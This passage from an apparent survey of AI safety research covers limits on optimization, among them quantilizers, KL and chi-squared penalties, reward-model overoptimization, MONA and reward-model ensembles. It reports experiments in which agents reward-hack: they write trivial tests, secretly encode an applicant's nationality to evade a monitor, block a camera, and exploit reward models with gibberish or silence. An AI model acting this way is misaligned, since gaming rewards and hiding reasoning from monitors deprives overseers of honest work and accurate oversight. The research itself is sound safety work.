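The quantilizer's cap on probabilities supports a weaker claim. If one action in a million under the base distribution starts a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it in each decision. By Armstrong's inequality, this action will probably rank near the top, so the actual chance may be close to that limit. Over 10,000 separate decisions, the agent could then have up to a 63% chance of starting a maximizer, and once may be enough. A quantilizer is therefore unlikely to start a maximizer when its base distribution makes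 such actions extremely rare, but it doesn't reject an action for starting one.

### Penalties on effort, time and impact

A designer can also penalize effort. In the example with unreliable paint, suppose each car reduces the agent's utility by 0.00001. The second car raises the probability of success by 0.000999, which is more than the penalty, but the third raises it by less than 0.000001. The penalty therefore gives the agent a definite reason to stop at two cars, which a cap does not.

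The agent still maximizes something, now success minus measured effort, so the effort measure becomes another proxy. For example, the agent might use little effort of its own by building a second AI to do the work, so designers would have to count the second AI's optimization too.

Time limits have a similar weakness. One of Armstrong's commenters preferred agents that maximize until they meet some criterion and then stop. People usually also want such an agent to finish quickly, and someone pointed out in reply that this makes it a maximizer of speed. An agent that loses utility for every second it takes has a reason to use every robot it can get, even to paint one car. A deadline without a bonus for speed avoids this, but it stops only the agent, not any machines the agent has left running.

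Low-impact objectives address side effects directly by penalizing an agent for how much it changes the world beyond its task. An agent told to paint a car, for example, might do so while disturbing as little else as possible. But a maximizer would keep looking for strange plans that lowered the penalty, if only in the twentieth decimal place. This search could find even a subtle flaw in the impact measure.

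Mild optimization limits how hard the agent searches, while a low-impact objective changes what it searches for. An agent that is only mild might find an easy plan with enormous side effects. *Mild optimization* therefore recommends combining the two with a small, achievable task. The agent would find a plan with fairly low impact and accept it, without trying to minimize its impact. This would put less pressure on the impact measure, and the measure would exclude some of the plans that mildness alone allows.

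### Aiming for a range

Aspiration-based agents aim for a range of acceptable results instead of maximizing a quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an algorithm for such agents. Co-author Jobst Heitzig also started SatisfIA, a research project on these designs.

The designer chooses some quantities to measure, called evaluation metrics, and an aspiration set of acceptable values for their expected totals. Someone who wants ten pieces of fruit, any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each could use

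$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a \ge 0,\; c \le o+a = 10\}$$

where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the cost. The agent never combines the metrics into a single score. The set only has to be convex, so that any average of acceptable points is also acceptable.

As an example of the algorithm with one metric, suppose an agent should buy between 9 and 11 litres of paint on average. If it goes to a wholesaler, its expected total could be anything from 12 to 20 litres, depending on what it does next. If it goes to a small shop, the range is 0 to 8 litres.

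The agent first picks a candidate action by any method its designers like. If it picks the wholesaler, 9–11 litres is out of reach, so it shifts the target for that action up to 12–14. It then finds an action that errs in the other direction, the small shop, and shifts the target for that one down to 6–8. Choosing each with equal probability gives an average of 9–11. If the wholesaler's range had included 9–11, the agent could have just gone there.

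Suppose the agent goes to the wholesaler and remembers its new target of 12–14. When it arrives, it learns how much is in stock, which tells it whether the range of possible totals is 11–15 or 13–25. The two ranges were equally likely, and they average to the 12–20 it expected. The centre of its target, 13, was an eighth of the way up the expected range, so the agent puts its new centre an eighth of the way up the actual range, at 11.5 or 14.5. These average to 13, so the agent still follows its plan on average. If the range is 11–15, a two-litre target centred on 11.5 doesn't fit, and the agent narrows it to 11–12. It repeats these steps until the task ends.

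With more metrics, the agent uses several reference policies to map out what it can achieve, d + 1 policies for d metrics. With two metrics, the expected totals of the three policies form a triangle. Dima and colleagues prove that if the initial aspiration overlaps the region these policies span, the agent's expected totals will fall inside the aspiration set. Computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions and polynomially with the number of metrics. They don't prove a limit on the time needed to find suitable reference policies, but in their tests on random environments it grew roughly in line with the number of metrics.

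This guarantee requires a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to a state it has left. Preliminary experiments with one metric suggest that reinforcement learning could find the reference policies in more complicated settings, but the agent would then have only estimates of what it could achieve.

The guarantee also covers only averages. In the paint example, the agent ends up with roughly 13 or 7 litres, and perhaps never 10. An agent that should paint one car on average could paint a million cars with a probability of one in a million. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce the variance of the total, or using the probabilities of events as metrics. A designer could ask for exactly one pink car with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The upper limit excludes the plan that reaches 0.99999999, which a satisficer would accept. It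 doesn't exclude a reckless plan that works 97% of the time, or an extreme one that the agent deliberately skips 3% of the time.

Safety therefore depends partly on how the agent picks its candidate actions. Dima and colleagues suggest, for example, avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, or staying close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against minimizing unpredictability or distance from the default policy outright, and propose choosing at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be picked. *Mild optimization* recommends the same precaution for impact measures.

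If the aspiration has no upper limit below the best possible result, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But its targets can shrink as it acts and may later fall below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer. An upper limit also weakens Armstrong's argument, because an agent that maximized the metric would overshoot it. The paper doesn't deal with self-modification, though, and a helper that worked extremely hard to land inside the range would still be acceptable to the agent.

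### Goals with a set point

Homeostasis offers another model of bounded goals. Living things keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range, and too much is as harmful as too little. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (2025), Roland Pihlakas, Sruthi Susan Kuriakose and Shruti Datta Gupta recommend goals of this kind for AI. Pihlakas argues that such goals lower the stakes of each objective and so give an agent less reason to do anything extreme.

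A set point removes the incentive to accumulate ever more of something. If an agent should keep 100 units of food in store, having a million units is a failure. But if random events disturb the store, the agent can always make a deviation slightly less likely by adding sensors, guards and backup supplies. This is the same problem as the pink car. An ordinary thermostat avoids this behavior because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't search for plans, not because it has a set point.

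Giving an agent several goals at once might help. One of Armstrong's commenters argued that the more goals an agent has to satisfy, the harder it is for the agent to neglect something its designers left out, because an omitted good is likely to depend on a listed one. This is plausible when goods support each other, but when they compete for resources, as in the models of incomplete proxies that Neth studies, a longer list can leave less for the omitted ones.

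For goals without a natural upper limit, Pihlakas and his colleagues recommend diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between two goals. If it adds up the units, a 10–0 split scores the same as 5–5. If it adds up the square roots of the two amounts, 10–0 scores 3.2 and 5–5 scores 4.5, so the agent prefers the even split.

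### Language models with bounded goals

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models stick to such goals over time. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models now several generations old. Each model ran each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, it received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and answered with one or two whole numbers.

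| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a regrowing resource at a steady rate | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, often in repeating loops; Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much |
| One set point | Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two set points | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models pushed one quantity far past its target in some runs |
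| Two open-ended goals | Divide up to ten units per step, with diminishing returns | Both models often gave everything to one goal |

The failures usually came after a period of good play. In one run with two set points, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. Then one began to climb and finished 227 above its target. In another run, the model raised its consumption of one resource five units at a time until it was consuming 325 units in a step. That quantity ended nearly 11,000 above its target.

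In one run with two open-ended goals, Claude 3.5 Haiku had totals of 149 and 151 after seven steps. From step 11 on, it gave all ten units to the first goal and finished with 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results considerably but didn't eliminate the failures. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split but was giving everything to the second goal within six steps.

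Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no failure rates for the experiment. They present selected runs and describe the patterns in them, partly because runs fail at different times and in different directions, which averages would hide. Some runs succeeded throughout. Their abstract says the models "often" drift into runaway behaviour, while Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says they "occasionally" do. A count of failed runs would have shown how common failures were without hiding these differences, but readers have to compile one from the raw logs.

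The best-rewarded action was also the intended one, so these failures weren't reward hacking. Pihlakas notes that the models carried on even after the rewards turned negative. It's also doubtful that the models had become maximizers. In the task with two set points, they could consume any amount, so a model trying to maximize consumption could have chosen an enormous number straight away. Consumption that rises from 75 to 80 to 85 looks more like a model continuing a number pattern from its own history.

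The paper's explanations include this kind of self-imitation, a habit of maximizing picked up in training, and training that adds up separate rewards. A later version of *BioBlue* favours self-imitation in its abstract, but leaves open why the problem appears only when a model has more than one objective. If self-imitation is the cause, a better-bounded goal may not help much, because the model is no longer acting on its goal.

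In his blueprint, Pihlakas planned to measure automatically how often and when runs fail, and to try remedies such as shorter histories, repeated reminders of the rules, and returning the model to an earlier point in the run. Testing shorter histories would be especially useful because the tasks can be done without any history. Three Laws, the research collective behind this work, published an agenda for training models with diminishing returns in December 2025 and an experiment on obedience in July 2026. Its list of posts through July 2026 includes no results from the planned tests.

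## What happens when optimization is limited in trained models?

Developers of language models already limit how hard they optimize. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is the proxy U, and what people really want from an answer is V.

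Developers can limit optimization by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting model, or by stopping training early. They can also leave the policy unchanged and pick the best of a modest number of answers. For agents that act over many steps, they can train each action on rewards from fewer future steps. Most tests of these limits use artificial settings, where researchers can measure V as well as U.

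### What a KL penalty does

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

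*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

In Gans's example, output A is common and good, B is common and mediocre, and C is rare, with the highest proxy score and the lowest true acceptability. A KL penalty gives these results:

| β | Probability of C | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
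| Very large (no optimization) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0.40 |

The best setting does nearly as well as sampling from the top half, which gave 0.88. But even when the penalty works, it also limits improvement. At β = 0.1, the policy still produces the mediocre output B 19% of the time. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that a proxy misleads training only where it ranks two outputs in the wrong order. Here the proxy correctly ranks A above B and wrongly ranks C above A, but the penalty holds back the shift from B to A as well as the shift from A to C.

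A KL penalty also differs from a quantilizer in that it doesn't limit the factor by which a single output's probability can grow if its score is high enough.

### The gold reward model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how V changes as a language model optimizes U. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

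The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under the second, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

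Best-of-n rarely uses enough samples to lose everything it gains from optimization. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, losing the whole gain would take about five million samples per question. OpenAI explains in a post on the method that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats of KL divergence from the original model, in settings such as summarization, before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. A modest n therefore limits optimization, and its main drawback is the extra computation for every answer. It can also perform well. In WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement learning model.

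Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak gold score. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

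A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This is mildly encouraging, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they didn't think either policy was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

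Surprisingly, the gold score at any given distance from the original policy was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between U and V. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal errors would only have slowed the score's rise. The policy probably began producing answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

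Developers can also collect new labels partway through training and fit a new reward model to them. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round and the distances covered in each round sum to d, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

In these experiments, the gold model's scores are the true value by definition, so they don't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

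### How much optimization can the data support?

Later experiments found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on human comparisons in a single step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true value and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these algorithms too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

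Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If the policy may move K nats and the reward model has learned from M comparisons, then the expected gain in true reward is at most

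$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms in the minimum come from separate limits. Moving a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by K nats of KL divergence can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average the policy can't do better than the best relevant answer among them. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise the second limit, but it may still exploit the reward model's errors.

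Doubling the data therefore adds at most about one bit to the useful amount of optimization. The method Aouad and colleagues construct to show that such gains are achievable adds only half a bit per doubling. Doubling the attainable gain requires increasing the number of comparisons from n to roughly n⁴. If the model is even roughly right, collecting more labels is a very slow way to make strong optimization safe.

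The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiment measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment supports steeply diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

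These results are for the best n, which Aouad and colleagues found by checking the gold scores. A developer can't check those scores and would have to estimate the best n from the rule or from occasional human judgements.

The path a policy takes during training can also matter, not only how far it moves. Some developers periodically reset the reference model, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent policy instead of the original one. In theory, k such stages with penalty β should end at the same policy as a single stage with penalty β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two methods reached similar reward-model scores, as expected, but that resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to the training path, which formulas for the final policy don't account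 for.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists other ways that reasoning models exploit their rewards: meaningless repetition, reasoning that never solves the problem, and correct final answers reached through incorrect logic. If the reward depends only on the final answer, limiting KL divergence doesn't add any reward for correct reasoning.

### A small KL can hide a large exploit

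*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward U while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If the true utility V is light-tailed, these policies' average V is no better than the original model's.

The strategy is to produce outputs with enormous errors, but only rarely. Suppose the error follows the power law P(X ≥ x) = 1/x³, and a policy copies the original model except that it sometimes picks an output whose error is above a cutoff.

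| Cutoff for the error | How often the policy picks such an output | Rise in average U | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

The rarer the exploit, the smaller the KL divergence. By the last row, the policy ordinarily behaves almost exactly like the original model, so V has hardly changed, but U has risen as much as before. The KL divergence is small because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability over the policy's answers. The outputs in the last row have become 10 trillion times as likely, but the logarithm of that is only 30, and they make up only one in 100,000 answers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 couldn't make any of these changes.

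Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises V without limit if V has no upper bound, V and the error are independent, and both are light-tailed.

Researchers measured the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution, with no sign of a heavy tail. On random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's scores also had light tails, but the results for Starling were ambiguous.

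Then they searched directly for texts with very high Starling scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and an average score only 0.026 higher. That is a very small gain for so much KL, so the policy couldn't use the exploit in the table, at least with the texts the search found.

A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues' positive result also requires the error to be independent of V, which they say it probably isn't in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the harmful policies, which are only some of the many that score highly. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF has worked so far, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent rewarded for its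 profits could have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still describes finding the conditions under which optimizing a proxy stays safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

### Penalizing where the agent ends up

An agent can also go wrong through many small changes that each look harmless. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of an insulin-dosing system whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. At each moment, the system gives only slightly less insulin than a sensible base policy would, but over time the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

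Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the change in probability itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right]$$

Here μ_π and μ₀ are the frequencies under the new policy and the base policy. Chi-squared is very sensitive to rare exploits. From the first to the last row of the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, but chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

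The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee. If the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In Gans's example, r is 0.88. Sampling from the top half raises the proxy by 0.98 standard deviations, with a chi-squared of 0.96. The formula then guarantees an expected acceptability of at least 0.83, and the actual expected acceptability is 0.88. The maximizer has a chi-squared of 49, which lowers the guarantee to 0.37, and its actual result is 0.40. A developer could calculate these guarantees without knowing V for each output, but would need to know r and V's average and spread under the base policy.

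If r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, the factor √(1 − r²) plays the same role as sin θ in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. In both cases, the proxy has to rise fast enough relative to the distance moved.

The five environments in the experiments were traffic control, pandemic management, insulin dosing, watering tomatoes on a grid, and RLHF. In the first four, the base policy was a plausible way of doing the task. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

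| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 (actions only) | 9.17 |
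| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Unlimited optimization did worse than the base policy in every task. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. The usual KL penalty prevented such failures but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

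With chi-squared, the agents got about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and insulin but only 11% in the pandemic task, so even the better limit can give up most of what optimization could achieve. In RLHF, chi-squared gained only slightly more than KL. Penalizing states makes no difference there, because a chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

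The comparison also overstates how well every penalty works, because each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer with only the proxy would have to choose the strength some other way, though chi-squared on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty. The chi-squared penalty is harder to apply, however, because no formula gives the frequencies directly, so a second network has to learn to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

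*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) extends the chi-squared approach to robots that plan by sampling many possible movements and scoring them with a learned reward. It derives a limit on selection that the planner can check while running, and a threshold below which the planner shouldn't search at all.

### Staying close to an imitator

All of these penalties rely on the base policy being safe, but a language model's base policy is usually only an imitator of human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such an imitator doesn't keep an agent close to the people being imitated.

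Suppose people never take some dangerous action, but an imitator gives it a 1% chance because it has too little data to rule the action out. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action and they never do.

The problem is worst in new situations. A Bayesian imitator weighs every possible program for human behaviour and favours short ones. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, and then does whatever maximizes the reward. Data from before that event can't distinguish the two. If the change takes 20 extra bits of code, the imitator must give the second program at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the first. An agent can then wait for the unprecedented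 event and maximize its reward from then on, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over the rest of its life.

More human data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and higher scores earned the agent more reward. For a conversation of up to 256 tokens, the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the base policy, which was the original Mixtral.

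The agents used most of their KL budget early, to switch to silence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a conversation in which neither side said anything scored quite well. Once an agent had established the pattern, continuing it added almost no KL. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor an episode's total KL rather than its average per token.

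GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably exploiting the base model's uncertainty about how people behave.

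Silence is a harmless failure, and the experiment doesn't test the whole theory. It doesn't show that the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, which the theorem depends on. The theory also concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer could run. But the basic weakness appeared in a real model under a fairly tight limit.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any reasonably plausible account of how people behave. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of asking a person for help. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people themselves. The agent would ask for help less often over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version. Staying close to the imitator would also rule out some strategies that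 are better than anything people would do.

### Limits at the moment of choice

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer can adjust n without retraining. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies two variants that give finer control. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^{λU}, where U is the answer's score. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scores are evenly spread, it comes within about 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized policy, which takes far too much computation to sample from exactly.

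The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. It needs examples with both proxy and true scores, and it relies on the true reward having only one peak. That assumption is reasonable if the proxy becomes unreliable above a certain score. But if the proxy is misleading in two separate ranges of scores, the true reward can peak twice, and the method may settle on the lower peak.

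Another option is to select more cautiously among the same answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can be suboptimal in general and proposes a pessimistic method that makes better use of extra samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) develops a form of pessimism that works with a single existing reward model, without retraining it. Pessimism reduces the influence of doubtful high scores, so it can also pass over excellent answers.

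### A shorter planning horizon

None of these limits changes how far ahead an agent has a reason to plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something now that makes its later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximizes only

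$$r^{\text{immediate}} + r^{\text{approval}}$$

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

For example, suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 point for valid tests and up to 1 more for passing them. Thorough tests lead to an average total of 1.6 points and trivial ones lead to 2, so ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 1 point immediately, so the agent learns to write thorough tests if an overseer who thinks they are more useful gives them even a small bonus.

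Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It got a high reward in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent got a lower training reward and did much better on the good tests, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the wrong agent.

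In a second task, an agent reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for any mention of the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to encode the nationality secretly and use it in the decision. In a third task, a simple agent on a grid blocked a camera to collect a reward twice. MONA prevented the hack in all three tasks, and noisy approval could still work well. But if the approval depended on the outcomes of the agent's actions, multi-step hacking could return, because the agent again had a reason to influence later results.

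MONA does not prevent single actions that score well but are bad, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The agent also has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA only stops training from rewarding long-range hacks, so a model could still carry one out for other reasons.

The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A Go program trained with MONA and human approval would probably not have learned it. They considered this drawback too great to justify using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025, whose risks they thought were limited, and recommended studying it for later systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

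## What happens when the reward is improved in trained models?

Limiting optimization usually rules out some good answers along with the bad ones. A developer can instead try to improve the reward so that it misjudges fewer answers. This is the practical counterpart of looking for an exact target, but the improved reward may still fail later or in a different way, so it is not yet a true name.

The most useful evidence about an improved reward is whether true quality still falls late in training, as it does with an ordinary reward model. The developer still has to know when to stop training if the better reward only delays the fall or makes it shallower. If the fall disappears, the reward has survived optimization, but only as much as the experiment applied. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, larger reward models raised the peak in true quality but did not eliminate the fall.

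### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models make somewhat different mistakes even when they are trained on the same data. A developer can therefore train several and distrust any answer they score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance.

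Suppose three reward models give a good answer scores of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, and give an exploit scores of 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Combined score | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The average still favours the exploit, but the two cautious methods don't. None of these methods would help if all three models gave the exploit a 3.

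Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers often disagree. With best-of-n, the gold score did not fall under either cautious method, even at 12,500 samples, but it did fall under averaging when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods made the fall smaller but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

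In a second paper from 2023, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached the more negative conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs would choose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

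Ensembles benefit from this kind of disagreement. In best-of-n tests on summarization, a larger evaluation model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model above the original model's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. With reinforcement learning, the evaluation model's scores still fell in some runs, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, where they fell only with the smallest reward models. Another evaluator, which was not trained on the same preference data, detected more reward hacking.

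Ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking because all their members shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where strong optimization tends to lead.

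*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work, which mostly looked for ensembles that need less compute or have more varied members, for example by letting the members share most of one network or by averaging their weights.

### Attacking the reward model first

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors before training a policy on it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate attacker for this. The attacker writes answers that the target reward model scores above its usual level but that a second reward model scores very low. Its own reward is roughly

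$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is greater than 1.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, accepted answers without punctuation.

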